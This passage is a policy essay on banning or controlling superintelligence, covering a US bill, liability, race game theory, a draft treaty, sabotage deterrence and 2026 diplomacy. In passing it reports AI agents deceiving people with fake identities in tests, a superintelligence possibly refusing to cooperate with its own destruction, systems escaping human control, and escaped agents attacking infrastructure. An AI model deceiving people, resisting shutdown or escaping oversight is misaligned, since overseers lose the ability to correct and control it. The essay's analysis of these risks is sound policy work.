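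At a lower threshold, the bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason counts six, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Reason, it would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

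The third level is a pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

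The department would belong to the president's cabinet and take advice from a board of scientists. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, although such a system might not cooperate.

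People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains would force them to dissolve and stop doing business for good. They could also forfeit property connected with the violation. In their announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

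The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. A laboratory director who had publicly put the risk of catastrophe at 10% would have given prosecutors useful evidence that she knew of the risk. That is fair in one way, since she would be answering for her own stated beliefs, but it might also discourage directors from discussing the risk publicly.

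The bill has support from inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

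### Whether anyone could apply the bill

The training threshold is the easiest part to apply, because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of adjustable values in the model, multiplied by the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion adjustable values and 17 trillion word fragments would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand AI chips common in 2024, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, could do this in 29 days. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million.

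The pause would reach well beyond the few companies building the most advanced models. Meta used almost four times the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1, which it gave away in July 2024. The threshold would also miss a growing number of dangerous systems. If better methods cut the necessary computing by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and the pause would no longer cover it. Lawmakers could let the department lower the threshold, but the pause would then cover more models that are harmless.

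The definition of superintelligence is harder to apply. The first summary of Sanders and Casar's proposal, on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. The later version is better because it requires a system to exceed people across "most" domains, whereas the earlier wording might have covered an ordinary chatbot. But it still doesn't specify which people the system must beat. Today's best models can probably beat the average adult at most written exams in law, medicine and programming. They do much worse against specialists at real work, as the 12% score on GDPx in early November suggests. A system that beat the average adult at slightly more than half of all tasks would be illegal on one reading of the bill, but would fall far short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

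The result also depends on how someone counts tasks. If translating between each pair of a hundred languages is a separate task, there are 4,950 tasks in translation alone, and AI will soon exceed people in "most" tasks. If the list gives equal space to plumbing, nursing and running a school, AI will take much longer to do so. Congress could fix this by having the department publish a list of tasks and the human standard for each. Developers would dispute the list, but they could tell whether they were breaking the law.

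The other definition, being able to disempower humanity, is much closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test for it. Whether a model meets it also depends on how the model is deployed, because a million copies with internet access could do things that one isolated copy could not. The department would have to infer the danger from abilities it could measure, which is presumably why the sponsors listed the precursor traits.

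Existing systems already have those traits. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The fake identities in AISI's tests show that current agents can also deceive humans. If courts read the bill literally, it would ban the leading products of every major AI company from the first day and make possessing one illegal. Tom's Guide, however, says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

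Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about its potential in medicine. For that to be true, the courts would have to read the traits narrowly or Congress would have to rewrite them. A better version might set a measurable level for each trait. For example, it could bar a company from letting an AI system start training its successor without a named person's approval. This rule would not cover an AI assistant that helps an engineer find a bug, even though such help also speeds up AI research a little.

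Ending the pause could be a problem too. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and issued its main mortgage rules 18 months later. At that speed the pause would last two and a half years. A president could make it last much longer by leaving a few posts empty, or cut it short by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

### What the November elections changed

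Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and that both versions of the bill were still in committee afterwards. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

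Landes reports that communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. The voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, so the results don't show that they want a ban on superintelligence.

Casar seems to have adjusted to this. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would do nothing except stop recursive self-improvement until people have better control of it, and he thought some Republicans might support it. This is more realistic than a new cabinet department, and it would target the process that could make AI improve too fast for governments to react. But according to Reason, the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, and a bill about nothing else would need a very good definition.

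### Why lawsuits and insurance cannot do the whole job

Some people would prefer to let companies build what they like and pay for any harm they cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful, and it may know better than any regulator which precautions work. Europe is moving slightly in this direction. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products cover software, including AI. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. The rules protect only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them.

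Liability works best when the company can afford the damage. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $5 billion on preventing the disaster, even though spending up to $200 billion would be worthwhile for the world.

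Insurance can narrow this gap, because an insurer that may have to pay will want to inspect. In the nineteenth century, American insurers sent engineers to examine the steam boilers they covered, which helped prevent explosions. A law could require AI companies to buy insurance too. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn the causes, and no explosion was large enough to bankrupt the whole industry. Nuclear accidents are already too big for ordinary insurance. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps the total at around $16 billion.

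Liability and insurance both fail completely when the harm is extinction. Nobody would be left to sue, and the company would have lost everything anyway, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful. An insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it could cover that risk for free and would have no financial reason to inspect the company. A permanent loss of control would have much the same result if people survived but their courts could no longer enforce a judgment.

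The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution: make companies pay for near misses. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. If a court values each life at $10 million, the expected loss of life is $1 billion (1,000,000 × $10 million ÷ 10,000). The court could add that amount to the ordinary damages, so the company would pay for the risk before a catastrophe that might leave no one to collect the money.

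This is a good idea for accidents that come with warnings, but American courts would have to depart from their usual practice to adopt it. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and here they would be 100 times. A judge would also need an estimate of how likely the worse outcome was, and experts would disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about the risk of extinction. Most importantly, the method works only if a smaller accident happens first. If a machine behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower people, there would be no near miss to bring to court, and only a rule that applied before the machine was built could have stopped it.

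## Rivalry between states and the prospects for a treaty

The US bill to ban superintelligence would bind only people within reach of American courts. If the United States stopped and China continued, the ban might only change which country built superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

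### The case for racing

A hostile state with a superintelligence might break into its rivals' military networks, find their nuclear submarines and build an effective missile defence. The rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer protect them, and the state could dictate terms to everyone else. If the state were a dictatorship, machines could run its police and army, so it might never fall. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so people who care about humanity's long-term future can't dismiss this fear as nationalism.

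People who favour racing add that a country in the lead has time to be careful. If it is a year ahead, it can spend nine months on safety work and still finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

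The case for staying ahead is strong if a rival really is trying to build superintelligence and the winner could control it. If nobody could control it, it would hardly matter who built it. The leader also has to use its lead for safety. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that "we're going to keep it that way", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. A country can't keep its whole lead if it gives up most of it to proceed more cautiously.

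### Three dangers of a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing exposes a country to defeat, war and loss of control.

One objection to racing is that at most one country can win, and it might not be the one that started the race. This objection is weak by itself, because a country that stays out is even more likely to come second, but it becomes much stronger if racing makes the rival speed up. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an all-out American effort could create the competitor it was meant to beat. But China's intentions are hard to check and could change.

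The race could also cause a war before any state won it. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind might let a machine decide whether to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. States can use satellites to count each other's missiles but not to measure how good each other's AI is, so two rivals might both expect to win a war. A state that expects to be defenceless soon also has a reason to attack while it still can.

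The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects nuclear weapons, and others think spying would soon let rivals copy any breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike can still lead a state to attack hastily. The prospect of a decisive victory, which is used to justify racing, makes this danger worse because it gives the losing side more reason to attack before that victory happens.

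The third danger is that every country loses control of the machine. States racing to build a superintelligence will be tempted to cut safety work, and one that escaped human control could rule the winner of the race as well as the losers. No past arms race carried this risk, because the weapons had no aims of their own.

Advanced AI might also help keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could monitor arms control agreements and reduce misjudgements in a crisis. But both sides would have to trust the AI, and in a race they would have little time to find out whether they can.

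### An example with two states

Two rival states must each decide whether to race or hold back. As in the earlier comparison of decision rules, extinction is worth 0 and life with an aligned superintelligence is worth 120. If both states hold back, each gets 98, slightly less than the present situation's value of 100, because they have to pay for inspections. A state that races alone gets 120 × (1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. If *p* is more than about 18%, this average is below 98, so a state that is sure the other will hold back prefers to hold back too.

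In practice, neither state can be sure that the other will hold back. If living under a rival's superintelligence is worth 40, and each state has an even chance of winning when both race, then racing is worth (120 + 40) ÷ 2 = 80 to each, before allowing for catastrophe. The last column shows how confident a state must be that the other will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice.

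| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 72 | 36 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| 20% | 96 | 64 | 32 | 94% |
| 30% | 84 | 56 | 28 | 67% |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 20 | 34% |

A risk just above 18% is therefore not enough to produce restraint, because the states would need almost complete trust in each other. Inspections could provide some of that trust. If a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will cheat, but inspectors would catch and stop 60% of cheats, its confidence that the rival won't get away with cheating rises from 50% to 80%, which is enough for restraint when the risk is 30%.

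The example leaves out a lot. In it, both states know the risk and agree on it, whereas one real government might put it at 1% and another at 30%, and the first would race however much it trusted the second. With only two states, no third country can spoil the agreement. The numbers also leave out leaders' desire for personal glory and the interests of future generations. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse than 0.

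The chance of catastrophe is also the same whether one state races or both do. If it rose from 30% to 70% when both raced, because both sides cut corners, joining the race would be worth 24 and staying out 28, so even a state that expected its rival to race would do better to stay out.

### Why a shared danger may not deter anyone

In the table, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, however high the risk. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same pattern in a more general model, where two players choose when to launch an AGI and a catastrophe would hurt both equally.

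Here is a simplified version. A successful machine is worth 100 to whoever launches first and 20 to the other side. There is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side *D*:

- Going first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × *D*.
- Going second is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × *D*.

Going first is worth 56 more than going second, whatever *D* is. If *D* is 1,000, going first is worth −230 and going second is worth −286. Both sides would be far better off if neither launched, which is worth 0, but each launches because it expects the other to. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, because more launches become harmful on average while the advantage of going first stays the same.

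Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which safe development can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. The two results are compatible, because Abraham and colleagues model players who can still choose whether to start a race, while Tan models players already in one. It therefore matters a great deal whether China is racing to superintelligence yet.

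Tan's result also requires the risk to be the same for whoever goes second. If letting the rival go first gave it time for more tests and lowered the risk from 30% to 25%, going first would be better by only 55 − 0.05 × *D*. A state would then wait if *D* were above 1,100, so its decision would depend on the size of the catastrophe.

Tan expects small disasters to have little effect on a race, because they don't reduce the benefits of winning. The events of 2026 only partly fit this view. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace research, but no leading company or government left the race.

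Tan proposes that whoever launches an unsafe system be liable for the damage, and that the rivals share the prize. If the 120 in the example were split equally, each side would get 60 and neither would gain by going first. But no court could make a state with a superintelligence pay damages or keep its promise to share, so these remedies seem better suited to companies under one government than to rival superpowers.

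### What the draft treaty would do

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the treaty they want. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council and bring in as many other countries as possible. It would halt development toward superintelligence until researchers could build it safely, perhaps for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

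The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the US bill, and is below the about 4 × 10²⁴ operations DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.

Under a treaty, governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers, and would track every new chip from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025.

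At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether people were using them to run existing models or train new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking.

The treaty would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

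Members would enforce the treaty by restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and by using sanctions and visa bans against any country that refused to comply. If those measures failed, members would disrupt that country's project.

The 16-chip limit fits the training limits well. At the speed assumed earlier for these chips (400 trillion useful operations a second), 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. Ten thousand hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ in three days, too soon for most inspectors to respond, so the treaty depends on finding the chips before anyone uses them.

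| Measure | Against a secret project | Against more efficient algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | No help unless inspectors know where the chips are | Weaker every year unless members lower the limits |
| Chip tracking | Good for new chips, less good for those already sold | Weaker as dangerous training needs fewer chips |
| Inspection | Good at declared sites, but someone has to find the others | Inspectors may mistake a new method for permitted work |
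| Research limits | Weak, since a small team can hide | The only direct protection |
| Enforcement | Works only if members find the project in time | Harder as more countries become able to cheat |

Tracking new chips is the most promising measure, because few companies can make the most advanced ones and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Old chips are harder to track because companies have already sold millions of them. At about $31,000 each, 10,000 chips cost a little over $300 million, which many governments could afford. Smuggling is already a worry, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions scrutiny of alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips in November 2026.

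Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If they cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, as assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve in five years what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Members could lower the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. If research limits slowed these improvements to a tenth of their present speed, algorithms would become 3 times as efficient in a decade instead of 59,000 times. Research limits would be worthwhile even if they didn't stop every researcher, as long as they stopped most of them.

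Scher and colleagues list several serious drawbacks of the treaty. People would give up useful new AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Authoritarian governments might also misuse the controls, although Scher and colleagues think the current path is worse in that respect. They admit that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist, and suggest building up to one in stages.

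### Lessons from nuclear and biological arms control

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped limit their spread, along with alliances and American pressure. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure, so these materials play much the same role as chips would in the draft treaty.

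Inspectors still missed a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq ran during the 1980s, partly at a site they regularly visited. The world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, and states then agreed to stronger inspections that could reach undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. These failures were survivable because one more nuclear state doesn't end the world, but on the prohibition view a single secret superintelligence could end it.

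The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on germ weapons. Governments negotiated inspection rules in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought the rules would fail to catch cheats and would expose American secrets. Both objections would come up again in negotiations over an AI treaty.

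AI chips are fairly similar to uranium, but AI research is more like biology, because a small group can do it in an ordinary building and most of it has peaceful uses. The comparison between chips and uranium is also imperfect, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability has fallen by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not.

### Deterrence by sabotage

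Unlike the draft treaty, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats rather than agreement. If one state seemed close to dominating its rivals with AI, the rivals would sabotage its project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the great powers. They would combine it with controls on chips and with competition in other uses of AI.

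The main advantage of threatening sabotage is that states don't have to trust each other. A state that expects sabotage gains less by racing, which weakens the incentive to race in Tan's model. Large data centres are also hard to hide and easy to damage.

A state would find it difficult to know when to attack. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight, so a state could attack too late or for no reason. If the chance of a false alarm leading to an attack were 5% each year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 40%. The victim might be a nuclear power, and might respond by moving its work underground. Some historians think Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had a similar effect, because Iraq's secret nuclear programme grew afterwards.

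Under the draft treaty, members would also resort to sabotage if sanctions failed. But inspectors would give them better evidence before they attacked, and a state that cheated would already have accepted the rule it broke. Deterrence would probably work better as a way to enforce a treaty than as a substitute for one.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, states would have to stop one another from building such a machine at all, because a balance between states that both had one would not protect them.

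### Whether states already have a legal duty

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) combine two existing legal ideas to argue that states have a duty to regulate AI even without a new treaty. Under the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when harm could be irreversible. The human right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. Together, these would oblige states to act on the risk of extinction from AI even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

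International courts have moved some way in this direction. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate. But lawyers still dispute whether the precautionary principle binds every state, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. The climate opinion also concerned a harm that scientists have measured for decades.

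The right to life is also a weak constraint on China and the United States, the states where it matters most. In 1998 China signed the main human rights treaty that protects this right, but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but denies that the treaty gives it duties to people abroad. A government that favours racing could also appeal to the right to life, arguing that it must protect its citizens from a hostile state's machine.

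The only binding international treaty on AI so far is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues point out that it doesn't specifically address extinction. A duty that no court will enforce won't make a superpower stop, but it can still be useful because campaigners can cite it in national courts and diplomats in negotiations.

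### Where diplomacy stands

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports. A year later governments were discussing AI much more seriously but had not agreed on binding limits.

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, with other governments, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when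 AI crosses a capability threshold.

The world leaders' statement calling for the superintelligence race to be reined in had 22 original signatories. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, incorrectly counts 22 countries. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. The statement proposes no limit on what companies may build.

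Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks every country should license AI companies, halt recursive self-improvement, and shut companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Countries could do this without waiting for a treaty, and control of a large market such as the European Union's would give them real influence over companies. The threat of exclusion would not work against a secret government project that sells nothing.

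The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Bengio told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Altman said the most important decisions could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been the victim in July, was more worried about a few firms and countries holding all the power, and defended open models.

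The governments disagreed about who should regulate AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to share best practices. France called for an international framework, and China for stronger regulation and emergency response. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Four of the five members with a veto therefore wanted different things, which makes a binding resolution unlikely. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made germ weapons looks easier to agree on, because those weapons are already illegal and no government would have to slow its AI companies much to support it.

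Trump and Xi Jinping made more practical progress when they met in Washington on 24 September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says the dialogue was due to meet by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for all AI.

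An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent an accidental war. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who says the real questions are what counts as an "incident" and who sits at each end. A channel would not stop either country from building such agents, but a broader agreement can follow it. After coming close to nuclear war in October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests that August.

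On 9 November President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the Call's text. In it, governments, researchers and companies promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. That promise would cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

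The Dutch list has nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists only six countries but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

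The Paris Call has no penalties and sets no common limit on acceptable risk. The French safety group CeSIA says the call "lacks teeth". A company could promise to be able to shut down a model and still decide not to shut it down. The call could still make a later treaty easier, because inspectors will need shared tests and an agreed definition of an incident, and governments can work on both now.

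Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Such an agreement would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI but hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Without definitions, neither side could tell whether the other was following the safeguards.

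Five days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council of an increasingly "uncontrolled race" over AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. He called for urgent talks on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons, not superintelligence.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. If so, the best time to negotiate may be while American leaders still feel safely ahead, though they would then have the least reason to make concessions.
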